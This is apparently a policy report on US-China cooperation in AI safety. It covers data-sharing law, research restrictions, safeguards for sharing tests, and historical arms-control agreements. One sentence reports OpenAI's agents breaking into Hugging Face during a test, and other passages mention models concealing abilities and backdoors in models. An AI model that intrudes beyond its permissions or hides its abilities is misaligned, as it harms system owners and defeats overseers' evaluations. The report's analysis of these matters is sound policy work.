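A joint trial of inspection methods would require American and Chinese engineers to exchange technical data, and both governments have been making such exchanges harder. The September 2026 summit did little to change this. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two presidents agreed, including minor items such as the lease of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The item on AI includes the dialogue and the incident channel, but no arrangement for sharing data, test results or research.

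Leaving aside urgent incident messages, "data sharing" can mean five quite different things.

| What is shared | Example | Who gains | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and commercial data | A carmaker sends driving records from Shanghai to Munich | Companies, including AI developers | Tracking or blackmailing officials |
| Scientific data and joint research | Flu samples, earthquake readings | Researchers and the public in both countries | Turning joint results into patents or weapons |
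| Test methods and results | How a government tests whether a model helps build weapons | Testers, and users of the models | Learning to pass the test, or to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Reports of flaws and threats | A weakness in software both countries use | Anyone who runs the software | Attacking before the repair |
| Military data | Records of a near-collision between drones | Commanders who want to avoid the next one | Learning how to deceive the other side's sensors |

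### Personal and commercial data

Personal data matters to security because software can combine records that look harmless separately. Someone with phone locations, hospital bills and loan records could pick out the staff of a missile base and see which of them are in debt. The US Justice Department wrote its 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data to keep such records from China and five other countries, including Russia and Iran. Since April 2025 the rule has banned selling these countries more than 100 people's genomes, 1,000 devices' precise locations, or 10,000 people's health or financial records within a year. The ban applies even if the names are removed. A company that follows set security requirements may still give a Chinese supplier or employee access to the location, health or financial records, but not to the genomes.

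China restricts data exports regardless of who receives the data. Under rules from March 2024, most companies need a government security assessment to export the personal information of more than a million people in a year, sensitive information about more than 10,000, or anything officials class as "important data". Smaller amounts of personal information require only a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest require neither. The detailed rules for certificates took effect in January 2026. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) describes enforcement campaigns aimed at key sectors.

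In November 2024 China launched a Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative, which calls for data to move freely across borders, subject to each country's laws, and objects to governments citing national security too broadly to block it. Chinese officials have made similar complaints about American research policy, but China's own category of "important data" is also broad.

China's arrangements with Europe are modest. Germany's digital ministry signed a declaration with China's internet regulator in June 2024, and the EU and China opened a channel on non-personal data that August. European companies had complained that they couldn't send ordinary business data home from their Chinese operations. Both arrangements commit the parties to talk, without overriding anyone's privacy law. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data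 to China. Such talks might settle a trade complaint, but they have little bearing on whether either side fears the other's AI.

A newer American worry is the sale of training data, which need not be about people. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that US firms are selling AI training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that Washington could use existing law to stop them. The 2025 rule would probably not cover a collection of expert-written programming problems, which can improve a model without containing any personal records. China has been tightening its own technology controls. It is adding 40 AI, biotechnology and solar power products to a list of goods that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

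### The Science and Technology Agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It covers an estimated 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

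The agreement has produced a good deal of useful science. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits cooperation between the two countries with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine. But the Congressional Research Service notes reports that China withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines, and says China cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan in 2019. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from joint projects, which China commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States.

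The agreement lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year extension, backdated to 27 August, with changes the United States had wanted.

| Subject | Before | After December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Governments, and by encouragement universities and students | Governments only |
| Fields | Almost any scholarly subject | Basic research, such as climate, oceans, geology and flu |
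| AI and semiconductors | No general exclusion | Excluded, with other critical and emerging technologies |
| Data | No separate annex | An annex on openness and reciprocity |
| Visiting scientists | No explicit ban on detention | A promise not to detain, harass or bar them from leaving |

CSIS describes the data annex as an optional mechanism for agencies and sees it as a partial answer to China's 2021 Data Security Law, which made it harder to work with data there. China IPR (2025), a legal blog, calls the revised agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than nothing, and notes that American agencies must clear projects in advance. It also found that the Chinese text translates "regulations" with a word for lower-ranking measures, which could make it easier for officials to override the terms on who owns joint inventions.

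For AI, the exclusion matters more than any of this. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, names AI among the excluded technologies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted the State Department as saying that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". An exchange on AI safety would almost certainly need its own mandate, which the September dialogue could provide. A lawyer could argue that testing a model for dangers differs from developing one, but the officials who clear projects have little reason to take that risk.

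### American research restrictions in 2026

While Bessent was promising an exchange on testing, other parts of the US government were restricting scientific contact with China. In May, Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026) reported that units of the National Institutes of Health were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. NASA was reportedly warning some grantees that papers written with researchers in China might have broken its rules.

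On 29 May the White House budget office proposed a much wider rule, which would bar researchers from spending federal awards on collaboration with countries that the United States treats as adversaries unless the law expressly allowed it or a political appointee approved. The campaign group Stand Up for Science objected that a single Chinese member could force Americans out of a large international project, as quoted in Zhang (2026), *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*. Congress has blocked the rule, but only until 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

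The National Science Foundation (NSF) separately set limits on research collaboration in July. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) reported that from 1 October, organisations with NSF funding would have to certify that they were not collaborating with anyone on the government's restricted lists, which include Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China. Guidance from the University of South Alabama describes a narrower ban that covers only spending NSF money on such collaboration. That would not stop a researcher from paying for joint work from another source.

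The Pentagon updated its own list of problematic institutions the same month. The list has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and the additions include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

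There is a reasonable case for some of these rules. The Pentagon wants to stop unauthorised technology transfers, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called NSF's policy "commonsense" because it concerns institutions that are security risks or abuse human rights (AIP (2026)). Some of the universities listed do weapons research. But listing whole universities is crude. Fudan, for example, also employs Cai Cuihong, whose proposals for exchanging test methods are among the more detailed to come from China.

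These rules don't prevent officials from talking to each other, but they matter to the AI dialogue because much of the expertise lies outside the agencies with authority, as Xiao and the Asia Society study both found. A delegation can present a testing method that someone else wrote, but it will struggle to answer questions about it.

### What rivals could share about AI safety

Safety research can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it on the ratings, was developed largely to make models behave as intended, but it also came to be used to make them more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without also making models more capable.

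Joint work with a rival might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. The severity of each danger depends on the type of work.

| Area | What the two sides would do | Main danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much compute a developer used | Revealing details of chips, or planting a backdoor that lets a cheat appear to comply | Publish the code and pay people to find faults |
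| Protocols | Write common definitions, safety frameworks and security standards | Each side pushing standards that suit its own companies | Write down only what both already know |
| Infrastructure | Share software or a computing cluster | Using it to build stronger models, or tampering with it | Share general testing software only |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Revealing how to draw out dangerous abilities, or secrets about weapons and networks | Test for false or biased answers, or study what makes a test reliable |

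Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation. Protocols are safe mostly because they record what both sides already know. Verification research is safe when it confirms a claim without revealing anything else, as when an inspector checks a declared amount of compute.

The study weighs risks and leaves the benefits for later research, so its ranking shouldn't be the only basis for the agenda. A common glossary carries almost no risk, but neither government would learn much about the other from it. Verification research looks better when risk and benefit are considered together, since any cap on training would need it, and each side is more likely to trust equipment that it helped to design. Work on evaluations is riskier but would address the danger that alarmed both governments in 2026, a model that can find flaws in almost any software.

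A useful precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without authorisation from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything about the weapons. More AI safety methods would benefit both sides than could be shared without revealing how a model works. Advice on organising a team of testers is easy to give without describing the model, but explaining a technique for stopping a model from concealing its abilities could show how the model works.

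### A test protocol without the dangerous questions

The two governments can't exchange the questions they use to test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, because a good set of questions with answers is close to an instruction manual. Singer would also withhold specialist biological knowledge, but thinks the two sides can discuss how to structure a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They can share much of their testing method this way without sharing the questions.

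| Part of the test | Share it? |
|---|---|
| What counts as dangerous help, and how graders mark answers | Yes |
| Number of attempts, time allowed, and tools the model may use | Yes |
| Whether testers switch off the model's safeguards first | Yes |
| Practice questions on harmless laboratory work, with answers | Yes |
| The dangerous questions and answers | No |
| Prompts that draw out abilities a model normally hides | No |
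| Results | A score for public models, and perhaps only "pass" or "fail" for others |

The number of times testers ask each question can change the result. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 5 per cent of the time, a tester who asks once has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, while one who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance. Two governments could use identical questions and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and each might then suspect the other of hiding something.

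The harmless questions would show whether the two teams are running the same test. Each team could draw 200 questions at random from a shared pool and put them to the same public model. If the model can answer about 60 per cent of the pool, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 10 points between the two scores. A gap of 20 would mean the teams were prompting or marking differently. They could then mark each other's answers to find out which.

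Neither side would yet know whether the other's secret questions were any good. Each could send the other a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions plus some random text. Nobody can recover the questions from the code. When a government later retires some questions that have become safe to release, it can hand over that file and the other side can confirm that it hasn't changed. This would discourage a government from swapping in easy questions afterwards, but it would not stop one from writing easy questions at the start, at least until the first retired file came out.

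Even the shared material carries some risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise measure of a dangerous ability gives a target to anyone who wants that ability. They also point out that methods for testing a model can be hard to separate from methods for improving it. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. The list of things to withhold would therefore need regular review by people who know the latest techniques, most of whom work for AI companies.

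Companies have found such exchanges difficult even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two had published tests of each other's models in 2025, so the obstacle was presumably not technical. In China, only five of ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a column in *Jewish World Review*. Developers could publish more results without any agreement, which would give the official delegations test data to compare.

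### Software flaws and military records

If a government tells a rival about a flaw in software both countries use, the rival can repair it, which protects both countries, or use it in an attack. The United States and China each have reason to be suspicious of the other. American agencies are allowed to keep some flaws secret for intelligence work after a formal review. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, often before a repair exists.

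Xiao recommends that the two governments set up a way to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, but a case she describes shows how easily a warning can look like an attack. China's national vulnerability database said it had found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Xiao lists this as part of a cycle of mutual restrictions. Chinese organisations have been excluded too. By July 2026 Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing flaws that Mythos can find, to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

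The safest rule would be to send each report to the software's maintainer with a deadline for the repair, and to tell both governments at the same time once the repair is out. Chinese users of common software already benefit indirectly when a Glasswing member fixes it. In the other direction, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. This needed no agreement because Z.ai had already published the model.

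Military data is the hardest kind to share, and the September summit produced almost nothing on it. The closest thing was the two militaries' promise to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China, which involves old records rather than current ones. After a near-collision between two drones, exchanging sensor recordings might show that faulty software was to blame, but it would also reveal the range and resolution of each drone's sensors. As a compromise, the two sides could share only each drone's position every ten seconds, rounded to the nearest 100 metres, which would let investigators reconstruct most of the encounter. Data from inspections, such as visits to data centres, raises the same difficulty.

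### Shared assessments

Rivals can also agree on what the evidence shows without sharing secrets. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research on what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim edition of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN.

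Chinese experts use the report. Xiao borrows its division of AI risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects, and proposes it as an agenda for the official dialogue. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cites the report to argue that AI risk has become a global problem (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). This helps a little, because negotiators who use the same categories waste less time. But neither government can learn from the report what the other's unreleased models can do. American support has also weakened, since the United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026.

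In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to write yearly summaries of the evidence on non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who include scientists from both countries serving in a personal capacity. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Because Washington opposed the panel from the start, the panel's assessments will have trouble serving as common ground, however good the science is.

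China does not belong to the other main forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Its members have tested models together, using software that Britain and Singapore developed. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, and they now describe the network as one for AI measurement, evaluation and science. China formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

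MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's exclusion. The argument for excluding China is that allies, some of whom work with models before release, can discuss weaknesses in their models more openly without a rival present. That seems a good reason to keep China out of joint tests on unreleased models, but not out of discussions about how to run a test. Singapore would be a good place to start those discussions because it belongs to the network, has published its testing software and is on good terms with both governments. Xiao has also asked for meetings in third countries.

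### Whether scientific cooperation improves relations

Advocates' common claim that exchange builds trust as well as knowledge is hard to prove, because governments tend to start exchanges when relations are already improving. The Congressional Research Service, for example, describes the 1979 agreement as part of an American strategy to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China. Scientific contact and political friendship both grew in the following decade, but a common enemy could explain both.

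Figures on joint papers are better evidence of cause and effect. CSIS reports that Chinese researchers became Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors in 2015, while the two governments were already quarrelling over the South China Sea and commercial hacking. The number of joint papers fell after 2018, when the Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage and relations worsened generally. Chinese collaboration with the EU kept growing. Politics most likely reduced the cooperation with Americans, since the European figures should also have fallen if Chinese scientists had simply lost interest in foreign partners or if the pandemic had been the only cause.

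There is no comparable evidence that cooperation improved political relations. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and kept that position, though most American papers have no foreign author. These scientists kept working together through a trade war, with no visible effect on it. Similarly, Russia and the United States have continued to run the International Space Station together since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, probably because each needs the other's equipment, but relations between them have otherwise been terrible.

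Political disputes also interrupted scientific exchanges during and after the Cold War. In 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings with Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan and exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began exchanges on arms control and the security of nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

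One Cold War case suggests that joint measurements can help rival governments agree on how to verify a treaty. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about how to measure each other's underground explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. They signed new verification procedures in 1990, which allowed a 1974 treaty to enter into force.

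The official experiment followed a thaw between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, so it can't be credited with the goodwill between them. But it gave both sides the same measurements in a technical dispute that had held up a treaty for years, which goodwill alone had not done. Joint research on verifying AI agreements is the nearest equivalent today. It could also leave the two governments with methods that would still work if relations soured, provided they tested those methods together while their scientists could still meet.

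## What earlier agreements between rivals achieved

Rivals usually sign agreements when relations are already improving, and they often choose limits they would have kept anyway. A decade of low tension after a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the treaty was the cause. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, were already on better terms when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988.

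### The selection problem

Simply comparing rivals that sign agreements with rivals that do not can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states, and agreements have no effect on their risk of conflict. In 50 pairs relations are improving, and each pair has a 10 per cent chance of a military dispute next year. In the other 50 relations are getting worse, and the chance is 30 per cent. If 40 of the improving pairs sign an agreement and only 10 of the worsening pairs do, the signers will face an average risk of 14 per cent and the others 26 per cent. Anyone looking only at these averages would conclude that agreements cut the risk almost in half.

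Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing improving pairs only with other improving pairs, since the risk is then 10 per cent with or without an agreement. This method, called matching, works only if researchers can tell which relationships were improving, and governments hide much of the evidence.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why researchers cannot test the effect of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, by comparing history with and without it or by assigning membership at random. Some governments joined with no interest in nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted the weapons but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. Still others inherited the commitment from a previous leader and regretted it. The treaty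 restrained only the reluctant members, but nobody can identify them because every government has a reason to say it never wanted nuclear weapons.

States that already meant to comply with a treaty may be more likely to join it. This selection bias makes the treaty's effect hard to measure, but it does not show that the effect is zero. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted a critic's point that selection bias is a real problem, but argued that a treaty can both attract such states and restrain them later.

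Comparing the conduct an agreement covers with similar conduct it leaves out helps show whether the agreement had an effect. If both change equally, something else is probably responsible. Looking at what happens when relations get worse also helps, because benefits that came only from good relations should then disappear.

### What the statistics show

Non-aggression pacts, in which states promise not to attack each other, seem to be the simplest test of whether a promise can prevent conflict. Mattes and Vonnahme (2010) studied 75 pacts between states that could plausibly have fought. They found that the pacts made armed conflict less likely, though the effect weakened over time. They argue that a public promise discourages an attack because other governments become less willing to deal with a state that breaks its word. But the effect would also weaken over time if governments signed when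 relations were unusually good and those relations then returned to normal.

Lupu and Poast (2016) argued that governments use non-aggression pacts mostly to advertise a peace that already exists. A government that has ended a rivalry wants investors and its former rival's friends to know. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* summarises their test, which compared 137 pacts from 1900 to 2001 with 10,531 cases in which states did not form one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for rivalries that had ended within the past ten years was 0.037 among the signers and 0.007 among the others. After allowing for common threats, distance, power and type of government, groups at the top of the scale were more than five times as likely to sign as groups at the bottom. The association is strong, but an average of 0.037 also means that most pacts did not follow a recently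 ended rivalry.

The two studies partly disagree because they count different things. Only 29 of the 137 agreements have "non-aggression" in their names. Many of the rest are friendship treaties between newly independent states that had little to fight about. Twenty-two of the 29 date from between 1925 and 1941. The Soviet Union signed 12 of those, and Nazi Germany signed six. Both governments wanted to overturn the existing order, and a pact could keep their neighbours from allying against them while they rearmed.

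Germany and Poland promised in January 1934 not to use force against each other for ten years. Hitler feared a preventive war because his army was not ready for one. The Polish leader, Józef Piłsudski, doubted that peace would last even five years, but he was unsure of French help and wanted time. Germany used the time better than Poland did, and invaded after five and a half years. The pact did lower tension for a while, and both sides probably got what they expected from it.

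Other studies of non-aggression promises have reached conflicting results. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek found support for their argument that non-aggression clauses and procedures for settling disputes lengthen peace between allies. Other researchers have found no effect, or even more conflict. The evidence is more consistent for treaties that settle the dispute itself. *Signing Up for Peace*, which covers 1816 to 2001, found that neighbours were less likely to go to war once they had agreed on their border. Schultz and Jones also found less armed conflict after territorial treaties, and the way the treaties divided the land didn't fully explain the decline. However, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* notes that states violated simple non-aggression pacts more often. An AI agreement would resemble these pacts more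 than the border treaties, because it would leave Taiwan and the contest for technological leadership unresolved.

Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to solving the selection problem. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. A government's secret wish for nuclear weapons could still distort the comparison, because it would affect both whether the country joined and how it behaved later. But according to CSIS, such hidden factors would have to be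 quite large to reverse the finding.

There are also historical reasons to think the treaty itself has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. But inspectors missed a great deal in Iraq. In 1991, coalition forces found that the government had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 is enough for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and 133 countries eventually accepted stricter inspection rules.

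For the United States and China, the origin of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may matter more than its average effect. China's 1964 nuclear test surprised both Washington and Moscow, and the two Cold War rivals worked together to stop other countries from following, while both kept building warheads. So rivals can sometimes agree to keep a technology from third parties even when they won't limit themselves. Scott Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors follows the same logic. The treaty did little to make Washington and Moscow less afraid of each other, and the protocol has the same limit.

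Less is known about whether arms control reduces hostility between its own parties. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, compares treaties from 1816 to 1987 that limited weapons with those that set humanitarian rules for war. Both kinds seemed to hold down military spending for about three years, after which build-ups resumed. Serious disputes were rarer after treaties that limited weapons than after the humanitarian ones, but they had been rarer beforehand too. Military spending also fell shortly before governments signed the weapons limits. This is consistent with calm leading to treaties at least as much as the reverse. Because the thesis compares two kinds of treaty, it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

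Rivalry does not necessarily make major powers less supportive of arms control. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, used votes on 1,178 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted after the Cold War. Smaller states with a major power as a rival supported arms control less. Among major powers, having another major power as a rival made no substantial difference. Risse argues that major powers can shape the negotiations, so a smaller rival expects to accept tighter limits than it gets in return. Between two major powers, rivalry increases both the disadvantage of accepting limits and the advantage of imposing them. Governments give up very little by voting at the UN, so the votes are better evidence of their attitudes than of what they would sign. The study also leaves open whether China would see itself as a major power or a smaller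 rival in talks about AI, where it has reason to fear that the leading country would write the rules.

### Which European arms agreements lasted

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared 22 agreements between adversaries that set legally binding limits on conventional forces, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine in 2015. Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The conditions were a great-power rivalry, numerical limits on a country's whole armed forces, a demilitarised area, and delegation, meaning the parties gave an outside body real authority to monitor or enforce the terms.

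Lippert scored success mainly by how long an agreement worked. An agreement that worked for up to ten years scored 0, one that worked for ten to twenty years scored 0.4, and one that lasted longer but ended in suspension or withdrawal scored 0.6. Agreements scored 1 if they were still in force, had turned into a similar agreement, or were no longer needed because the parties had stopped being adversaries. He also allowed for context, such as whether the parties later fought and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1, five scored between 0 and 1, and four scored 0.

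| Type of agreement | Number | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivals, with national limits | 8 | 2 |
| Great-power rivals, without national limits | 7 | 6 |
| No great-power rivalry | 7 | 5 |
| Outside body with real authority | 10 | 8 |
| No such body | 12 | 5 |

Great-power rivals often kept their agreements, but seldom those that capped their national forces. The two exceptions are the settlements with the defeated states of the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German unification, and neither was an ordinary bargain between competing powers. The force limits that rivals did not keep include three sets of interwar naval treaties, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

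Lippert argues that a cap reflects the balance of power when it is agreed, but that balance keeps changing. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces balanced NATO's forces against the Warsaw Pact's. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved, several of its members joined NATO, and Russia grew unhappy with the treaty's limits even though no country had broken them. A cap on AI training would become outdated even faster.

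Lippert's method has serious weaknesses. Measuring success in years favours agreements that are recent or require little. The 1987 missile treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and lasted 32 years, but scores only 0.6. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia scores 1 because fighting has not resumed, although Russia violated parts of it. Lippert thinks the settlements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. His coding is also inconsistent. He counts the Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits, the Belfast Agreement on Northern Ireland and the Georgian ceasefire as demilitarisation agreements in his main table but not in his appendix. Under the main table's coding, 11 of 16 agreements with a demilitarised area succeeded, compared with 2 of 6 without one. The difference is much smaller under the appendix's coding, at 8 of 13 compared with 5 of 9.

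The ceasefires in Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had the same values on all four conditions in the main table, but the first two held and the third collapsed, which is a reason not to rely too much on design. Over 1,000 monitors worked in Ukraine under the Minsk agreements, but Russia may have considered control there too important to give up, however good the procedures were.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

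In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft of both sides made threatening passes. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the increase in these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and to the American war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together. In March 1968, Washington proposed talks on preventing them. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the navies' representatives signed an agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

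The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulates behaviour but does not limit the number of ships. The Federation of American Scientists lists its main rules. Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. They must use agreed international signals when manoeuvring close by, and warn nearby ships when submarines are exercising. Pilots must take care when approaching, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973, after the first annual review, the two governments added a protocol that bans simulated attacks on civilian ships.

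Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers meet every year to review them. This keeps most incidents away from foreign ministers, who might feel obliged to make a public issue of them.

According to Pedrozo (2012), the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The selection problem applies here too. Relations between the superpowers were improving in other ways, and American forces were leaving Vietnam, so the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

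The years after 1979 are a better test because relations became much worse. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In April 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) describes what followed in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, then reported two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it because Moscow could call a postponement a breach of the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

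The Americans attended the meeting in Moscow but turned down the lavish outings that usually came with it. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In the same year, American scientists suspended their joint meetings with Soviet colleagues.

The reviews continued through the early 1980s, though the hospitality was very plain. In 1983 the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. In 1985 Lehman, who had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow, said that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. If good relations alone had caused the earlier fall, incidents should have returned to their old level by then.

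The agreement very probably reduced the risk of a crisis, but there is little sign that it reduced tension in general. The early 1980s were among the most hostile years of the Cold War, despite the good record at sea. Conversely, in February 1988, while the leaders were getting on well, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through those waters, a question the agreement had never settled.

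Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, make a similar distinction between technical risks, such as ships manoeuvring too close together, and political ones, such as an encounter meant to challenge a legal claim. They note that close encounters in European waters increased after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although the 1972 rules were still in force. A narrow agreement can also keep working while covering less and less of the danger. Coastguards and other armed vessels outside the navy have become more active, but the old naval dialogues left them out, and the 1972 rules do not cover cyberattacks on ships, which did not exist when the rules were negotiated.

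### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not ban ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. It is the closest precedent for an AI agreement because it involved the same two powers and concerned software, which leaves few visible traces.

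The best-known evidence comes from FireEye, an American security company that followed 72 hacking groups it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) reported that FireEye found 262 successful break-ins in the United States and 25 other countries from the start of 2013 to June 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall over two years, and that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

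The timing is weaker evidence that the agreement worked. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 compromises in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. These seem to be intrusions active in each month, so a long one is counted several times. Almost half of the total fall had happened by July 2015, two months before the presidents announced the agreement. FireEye's own report, *Red Line Drawn*, says that the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, and that activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid bad publicity.

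Between April 2014 and July 2015 the number fell by about two a month. At that rate it would have reached about 20 by May 2016, but the actual figure was under five. The agreement, together with the pressure that led to it, might therefore account for around 15 of the total drop of 65 or more. This estimate is rough because it uses only three monthly figures.

The decline in Chinese hacking had other possible causes. FireEye mentions political and military reforms in China, wide public exposure of Chinese hacking and unprecedented action by the US government. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial spying. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that John Carlin, who led the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to those charges, and the decline began within weeks of them. Xi was also reorganising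 the army and fighting corruption, so he had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit.

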